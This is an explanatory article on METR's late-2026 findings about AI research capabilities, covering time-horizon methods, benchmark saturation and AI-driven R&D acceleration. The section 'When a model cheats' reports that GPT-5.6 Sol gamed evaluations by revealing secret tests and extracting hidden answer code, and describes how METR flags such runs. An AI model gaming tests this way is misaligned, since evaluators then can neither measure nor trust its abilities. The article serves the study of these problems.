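# METR's November 2026 evidence that public AI models' research capabilities are improving fast and becoming hard to measure

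## What did METR report, and why does it matter?

On 20 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, published results on how well AI models do work that goes into building AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* ("R&D" is research and development), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) claim that models are quickly getting better at this work and that their ability is getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, which people outside the company can use. AI companies also have internal models, open only to their own staff and perhaps a few invited testers, and these are often stronger.

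The post bears on the larger question of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Tests of public models give only partial evidence, because they measure what a model can do on set tasks, while the pace of research inside a company also depends on which models its staff have and how they use them.

### METR and the companies it tests

METR (pronounced "meter"), short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, so it can work through a task in many steps. For most of its history, METR measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also looked at whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain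 them.

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also says it has partnered with the British government's AI Security Institute and provided technical assistance to the European AI Office.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for the evaluations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, METR's founder Beth Barnes writes that METR is open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. For example, it excludes senior decision-makers, and such donations must make up less than half of its funding.

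METR's access and its freedom to write about what it sees vary from one arrangement to the next. Its website lists fifteen evaluation reports, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Companies took part in twelve of them, but not in the three on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

The evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shows what taking part can involve. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface and tested the model on five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. OpenAI set stricter terms for its GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In return, METR got material that ordinary users don't see, including the model's raw written reasoning.

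Anthropic has since gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that METR was free to publish the results of its risk assessments. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

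Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on these companies at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not one, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

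This objection is strongest when a company decides what METR may look at. It is weaker for a public model, which METR and other groups can test without the developer's help. The other groups can't repeat METR's work exactly, though, because METR keeps some of its tasks private.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI R&D acceleration is the speedup in AI progress that comes from using AI to do AI research and development. A company trains a model, and its researchers use that model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. The next model then arrives sooner, or is stronger than it would have been, and does more of the work on the one after that.

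A made-up example shows why people worry about this. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research, so that a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the models built in those six months double the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months. With a third doubling, the year's worth after that takes six weeks. Three years of progress at the old rate would then take ten and a half months.

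The doublings may not continue. Each advance may make the next one harder to find, in which case the gains would shrink each round and the loop would die down. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. The question matters because, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, with possibly enormous effects on national security and society.

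Companies have written this possibility into their own rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, the company must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to, say, faster growth in computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic assessment, judged on 6 November 2026 that Anthropic had already done so. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

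The main reason to test research skills, rather than just watch how fast AI improves, is to get an earlier warning. A speed-up becomes visible in the record of progress only after it has produced better models, and by then the feedback loop has completed at least one cycle. A test can show that a model has the skills for research work before those skills have had much effect. If the loop is strong, the months gained are when a company or a government could still prepare.

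However, a high score doesn't prove that research has sped up. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it asked separately whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

### Three terms for reading the results

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR estimates the model will complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

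A time horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates with new measurements, METR compares the human to a new hire or a freelancer with little background in the task, rather than to an experienced employee. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of office work.

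The measure also shows why a fast-improving model can be hard to assess. A test can distinguish between models only while they still fail a fair part of it. Once the best models pass nearly everything, the test is saturated, and a much stronger model scores about the same as a slightly stronger one. METR's suite was close to this point early in 2026. As Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

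The second distinction is between verifiable tasks and judgment tasks. The result of a verifiable task can be checked quickly and reliably, often with a program. One of METR's examples is a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard in as little time as possible. It is easy to check whether the small model reaches the standard, and the score is the time taken. A judgment task has no clear, fast check, so experts have to assess the result. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. AI research includes plenty of both. Making a training program run faster is largely verifiable, while choosing a research direction is a matter of judgment, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

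The difference matters because companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If a task is verifiable, a program can mark an enormous number of attempts. The method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Companies can therefore train their models hardest on the kinds of task that are easiest to test, so rising scores on verifiable tasks might overstate research ability as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, presents the central question as how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to other work.

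The third term is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI, a research group, statistically combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score for each model. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can still distinguish between models after the easier benchmarks have stopped being useful, and researchers can follow a single trend over time. The index doesn't cover abilities that none of the benchmarks test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work tasks from Epoch itself. None of them, including the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

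### What public models can't show

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases for lack of capacity. It tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Even a perfect record of public models would lag behind the models companies have internally, since a company can use a new model in its own research well before anyone outside sees it.

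In a recent case, METR (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and wrote down its observations on 23 September. METR believed the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These observations came out on 9 November, so for almost seven weeks anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models would have missed that step.

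It seems fair to treat results for public models as a minimum, because the best internal model can probably do at least as much on the same tasks. Outsiders can't tell from the tests how much more it can do, how much computing power a company has for experiments, or how much of the research its staff hand over to AI. METR needed inside information for its separate estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The November post offers less direct evidence of any acceleration inside AI companies, but it concerns models that others can examine for themselves.

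Kinniment and colleagues found that public models are still improving exponentially on verifiable tasks, using a task set that includes far longer tasks than before. The models do worse on work that calls for judgment, although the newest ones have improved at that too. METR expects trends on this harder-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

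## How is a time horizon calculated, and why does the method run out?

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to how long each task takes a person and how often the model succeeds at it. This works well as long as the suite has plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by the spring of 2026 METR was running short of them.

### Timing people on the tasks

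*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems that each have a nominal length of eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which take 1 to 30 seconds, to measure early models such as GPT-2.

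One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster. A program scores every answer, so every task has to be verifiable.

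METR then hired software engineers, machine learning specialists and cybersecurity professionals to do the tasks, and had its own staff do the very short ones. The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For the 21 tasks without a baseline, they relied on researchers' time estimates.

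When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts. Ordinary averages would have made the task lengths about 25% longer, according to a January note on the limitations of time horizons from METR (2026).

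METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, and the pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on to a task likely to earn them more. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the people who succeeded were probably the quicker ones. The official lengths of these tasks may therefore be too short, which would make the models' horizons too short as well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%.

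Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the human contractors. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, again because of the incentive to give up. It is still a reason not to equate a model's horizon with how long a professional can keep working.

### From passes and failures to hours

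Each model attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now says it routinely uses six. In each run, software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and returns the results of its actions until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on how much text it can process.

METR counts every run as a pass or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

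METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the predicted probability that the model succeeds, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and exp is the exponential function.

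Base-2 logarithms count doublings, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from the task's length, t, to the horizon, h. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p(t) is one half. The formula treats the step from one hour to two as equal in difficulty to the step from eight to sixteen. This is only roughly right, since Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes.

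For each model, METR finds the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Sixteen similar tasks together therefore count as much as four unrelated ones.

For example, a model with h = 16 hours and β = 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%, on an eight-hour task, which is one doubling below its horizon. On a 32-hour task, one doubling above it, the rate is about 35%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's original suite.

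The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = 0.8. At that length, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 16 hours 2.31 times leaves about 3.2 hours. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time therefore reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 3.2 hours or less. This fivefold gap is normal. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

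METR's March note on its statistical model (METR, 2026) uses natural logarithms, so readers who check its formulas may find a different slope. A β of 0.6 becomes about 0.87, but the horizons don't change.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because the curve becomes flatter. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, almost all free of faults. If one task in fifty were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

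METR also calculates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its data, choosing task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and fits the curve again to each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. It shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to have, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times or the shape of the curve.

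### What a 16-hour horizon means

The 16 hours in the example are human working time, not how long the model can work on its own. Many short jobs also don't add up to a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

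The figure doesn't apply to other kinds of work either. In its January note, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

Even in software, the length of a task in hours depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. In one case a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The comparison covered only a handful of problems, all of them short. If the ratio held for longer work, though, 16 contractor hours would correspond to about one to three hours for someone who already knew the project.

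A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours may pass some 16-hour tasks every time, fail others every time, and get mixed results on the rest. METR found this pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed another third every time. Its results on the remaining third varied from run to run.

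So a user can't simply hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. On the example curve above, the model's success rate is only about 92% even for a one-hour task.

### From the original suite to TH1.1

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one called TH1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because an instruction was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could score well without doing the work (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

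| | Original suite (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with human baselines | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

The added long tasks made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with TH1.1.

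The same model could still get a rather different horizon, as the 55% rise for GPT-5 shows. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to chance, and slightly to new testing software. A model's horizon depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it, and that collection can have few tasks of the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on a discussion forum, pointed out that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025.

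TH1.1 has even less data on its longest tasks. METR had human baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the other 26. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours. Within weeks of introducing TH1.1, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

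### Why the estimate becomes unstable

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores visibly stop rising. Scores on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, clustered around 90% and stopped rising because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A time horizon has no maximum score, so when METR's suite saturates, the estimate can keep climbing while its confidence interval becomes very wide.

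The method runs out because the horizon estimate depends on the slope, β. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks, and METR has nothing harder to give it. Its 50% horizon is about 20 hours if β is 0.6, about 44 hours if β is 0.4, and less than 12 hours if β is 0.9. To choose between these, METR needs to know how quickly the model's success rate falls on longer tasks, where it has the least data. A model that passed every task would have no measurable horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit its results better than a shorter one.

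This means a better record can produce a shorter horizon. For its March note, METR took the record of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a pass. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record describes a strictly better model. In the real record, a few failures on trivial tasks had made the curve's slope gentler, so it took longer to fall to 50%. Removing those failures made it steeper. The 80% horizon did move in the expected direction, almost doubling to over two hours. The difference between 9 and 12 hours is hard to trust when mistakes on the easiest tasks can produce it.

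A single hard task can also change a model's estimated horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That correction probably explains why METR now gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of Becker's 14.5.

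METR then added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its public chart on 8 May 2026. The Decoder gives METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The result is best read as a lower bound, because METR could not tell how far the model was beyond the range where its tasks work well.

It probably also understates the abilities of the model that Anthropic launched on 7 April. METR tested an early version, and Alexander Barry writes in a forum comment that this version seems notably less capable than the launched one.

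The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is difficult because people have to do those tasks too. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on a task, since some would have to leave their jobs.

### When a model cheats

The method assumes that a pass means the model did the task, but models have become good at fooling the programs that check their answers. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, did both more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the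 secret tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

To catch such runs, METR searches the records for keywords, has language models look through them, and has staff look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. By default, METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure.

Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raises the horizon to over 270 hours. Excluding them gives a horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

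None of these treatments shows whether the model could have done the task without cheating, which is what METR wants to know. A model may cheat on a task it is able to solve, and the standard rule then understates its ability. Accepting the attempts credits the model with work it didn't do. Throwing them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. TH1.1 has so few long tasks that losing a handful makes the upper end of the interval meaningless.

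METR believes that how much a model cheats also depends on the exact wording of the task and the instructions in the scaffold, so two careful testers could get different rates from the same model. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed models using forbidden methods on one RE-Bench task but reported that cheating made no meaningful difference to their results, whereas a year later it could change a time horizon more than twentyfold.

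METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

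## How did METR build longer and harder tasks?

METR had run short of hard tasks even before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier in June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tests didn't provide one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard, "production-ready" tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

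The model still had weaknesses, though some had little to do with the length of the task. It occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized information poorly.

According to Newsroom America, METR's newer suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

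### Longer tasks and more open-ended ones

A task can be very long and still have a result that a program can check, but an open-ended task leaves the model to work out what a good result would look like. For example, METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 used its Sunlight task, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). Two good reports could reach their conclusions in different ways, so METR can't write an answer key in advance.

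A program scored every answer in the original suite, and METR noted in February that the tasks that determined its time horizon estimates had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Tasks of that length are too short to measure the leading models of late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

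Besides a big problem, a long task needs clear instructions, a computing environment that keeps working throughout the attempt, and scoring that doesn't reward a model for skipping the work. Faults of this sort had already forced METR to revise or drop dozens of tasks when it moved to TH1.1. In a suite of long tasks, one broken task would distort the result more, because each run costs more and METR can afford fewer runs. This is probably why METR asked for tasks that were production-ready as well as hard.

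### Estimating how long a person would need

An accurate time horizon depends on accurate task lengths. METR timed people on most of its original tasks, but it estimated the times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite, TH2, are mostly estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in an appendix.

Cost explains much of the change. In a July note on measuring AI's ability to improve training methods, METR (2026) valued skilled contributors' time at $150 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, while one at a 200-hour task costs $30,000 and takes five working weeks.

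People also sometimes fail the tasks. If half of all attempts fail after running to full length, METR needs about six attempts to get three usable times, at a cost of $36,000 for a single 40-hour task. Thirty such tasks would cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of testing models on them.

In its July note, METR also estimated the human effort behind the public NanoGPT Speedrun without timing anyone. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of labour for each 1% cut in training time. It also had a language model judge how much effort recent contributions had taken, which gave a roughly similar figure.

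The agreement is mildly reassuring, but two interviews are little evidence to base an estimate on. METR calls the language model's judgments very speculative and warns that the true cost could be significantly higher or lower.

An estimate of a task's length also has to specify what kind of person is doing the task, because a contractor new to a project can need many times as long as one of its maintainers. For a week-long task, this choice can change the result more than any error in the estimate.

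The effect of an error in METR's task-length estimates depends on which tasks it affects. If the estimates were twice the true length for every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, because all the horizons would be wrong by the same factor.

Suppose METR had overestimated the lengths of only the longest tasks. Older models fail nearly all of those tasks, so their horizons would barely change. The newest models' horizons would be too long, and progress would look faster than it was. If METR had underestimated those lengths instead, progress would look slower than it was.

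ErnestScribbler tested the effect of errors like this in the reanalysis of METR's time horizons. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical contractor, which could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

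### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

Measuring AI research in hours leaves out some of its costs. In the July note, METR counts three costs: human labour, the text that a model processes while it works, and the computing power for experiments. Experiments make up a substantial share of the total at the leading AI companies, so an agent that needs little human help may still be expensive if it runs many of them.

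Checking the result is a separate expense that varies enormously. METR gives the example of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to find out how well a new pretraining method works on a leading model.

METR expects that some other research will take few resources to check, including improvements to post-training (later training that shapes a model's behavior), elicitation (getting the best performance out of a finished model) and the efficiency of running a model. For some questions that take many resources to answer, researchers can use a smaller test as a substitute, such as trying a pretraining idea on a small model first.

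Some research results are hard to evaluate because checking them is expensive, and others because they call for judgment. A new pretraining method has a clear measure of success, but obtaining it costs a great deal of money. METR can turn this problem into a practical test by shrinking it. A research report is quick to read, but two experts may disagree about how good it is, and someone would still have to judge a shorter one. TH2 has only a few judgment tasks, which METR researcher Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal in MIT Technology Review, called "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

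Choosing tasks that are easy to check can bias the results. METR's first criterion for a good optimization problem is that it resembles research at the leading companies. The remaining criteria, such as a single well-defined measure and steady past progress, mainly make the problem practical to study. METR acknowledges that these criteria narrow the test and, by simplifying AI research, could make agents look more useful than they are.

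### The Budget NanoGPT Speedrun

METR's main test of this kind is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest. In the public version, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, which makes it the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019.

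Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A loss of 3.28 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely options (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Every contestant has to reach the same loss, so only training time determines the winner.

The starting point in early 2024 was equivalent to 45 minutes on this hardware, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Contributors had cut the time to three minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. By March 2026 it was 85.56 seconds, roughly a thirtieth of the original time. METR estimates that cutting another 1%, which is less than a second, would take 16 hours of skilled work.

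Contributors get these gains by changing how the training works. One such change is Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that contributors invented for the speedrun and many others have since adopted. This is a large part of the case for using the contest to test AI research skills. METR (2026) argued in April that public contests are especially useful when the task corresponds to real AI research, because people can then compare agents' contributions with what humans have achieved over time. The main reservation is that the speedrun's model is far smaller than anything the leading companies train.

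The argument for a budget comes from METR's attempt to run agents on the full speedrun, which it described in July. METR started six long runs from the March record and gave the agents continuous access to four H100 machines for experiments. The agents used the machines freely, and experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR spent more than $10,000 before reporting preliminary results.

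With resources like these, a model can get a better score partly by running more experiments, so a comparison of two models partly measures how much of those resources each one used. METR makes a similar criticism of its own time-horizon method, which doesn't fully specify how much text, computing power or calendar time an agent may use, or how often it may check its score. The omission mattered little while agents stopped improving at a small fraction of what a person would cost, but it matters more once an agent is still improving after costing as much as a person would.

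The speedrun also measures performance more finely than a pass/fail task would. If passing required a 10% cut in training time, a model that achieved 2% and one that achieved 9% would both fail. Recording the actual times preserves the difference between them, so METR can tell models apart with fewer runs.

However, the same program takes slightly longer on some runs than on others, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest result will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance. To find out whether an improvement is real, METR has to run the final program many times and average the results.

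When METR did this in July, the apparent gains of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements. Even for the best models, METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes. A timed run can show that a change makes training faster, but the maintainer also has to decide whether it belongs in the shared code.

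Because the contest is public, an agent that METR starts from an old record may have seen later solutions in its training data or may find them online. If METR starts the agent from a recent record, other agents may already have found the easy improvements, which would make the new agent look weaker than it is. METR has to choose a starting point between the two.

A company could also train its models on the speedrun, which would raise their scores more than it improved their other research. As of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it did this. METR's preferred solution is to use several hard optimization problems, since a company is less likely to have trained on all of them.

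### Models, tools and access

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the models in the November results. METR had already tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and its approach had changed by then. Instead of a large suite, METR used a handful of tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to rate.

For its older software tasks, METR uses a simple scaffold called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model reasons about what to do, takes an action such as running a command, sees the result and reasons again. Companies often build more elaborate scaffolds around their own models. For instance, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

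A poor scaffold can make a model look weaker or more expensive than it would with a better one. METR thought its scaffold for the full speedrun was probably inefficient. It expected a better scaffold to significantly lower the cost of each improvement, but not to increase the agents' largest speedup.

Time also limits METR's testing. It had only ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, the same as with Opus 5.5, though it could see Mythos 5.1's written reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests, including Sunlight, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and the argument-rating task.

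With so few tasks, each one strongly affects METR's conclusions. METR judged how well Claude Mythos 5.2 does on verifiable tasks primarily from the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and what Anthropic had told it. If a model had trained on the speedrun, that could therefore distort METR's judgment in a way that having seen one of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 couldn't.

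## How fast are public models improving?

The length of verifiable tasks that the best public models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues estimated this from results on TH1.1 and TH2 together, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

A doubling time is easier to picture as growth over a year. If the horizon doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times a year and so grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 10-fold growth per year, 4.9 months means about 5.5-fold, and 2.1 months means more than 50-fold.

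The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 2.3 in doubling time, but by a factor of nearly ten in yearly growth. If the best model has a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 220 hours (five and a half work weeks) at the slow end, 400 hours (ten work weeks) at the central estimate and 2,100 hours (a full working year) at the fast end.

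The interval makes it hard to predict how capable models will be in late 2027, but it leaves very little doubt that they are still improving quickly, because even its slow end is faster than METR's original estimate of the trend. The doubling time is also more robust than the horizons used to calculate it. It changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

### Where the leading models stand

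On TH1.1, METR gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about two hours for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon METR had measured as of the start of 2026, has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

The Information reported that the best models of late 2026 can complete tasks about a work week long. If so, the horizon has grown roughly 7.5-fold since Opus 4.5. That is 2.9 doublings in about a year, or one every four months. This rate is well inside METR's interval, but the comparison is rough because "about a work week" is imprecise and the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

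The estimated rate of improvement depends on the lengths METR assigned to its longest tasks. If people would need only half as long for those tasks, the leading horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40. It would then have doubled 1.9 times in the year, or about once every six months.

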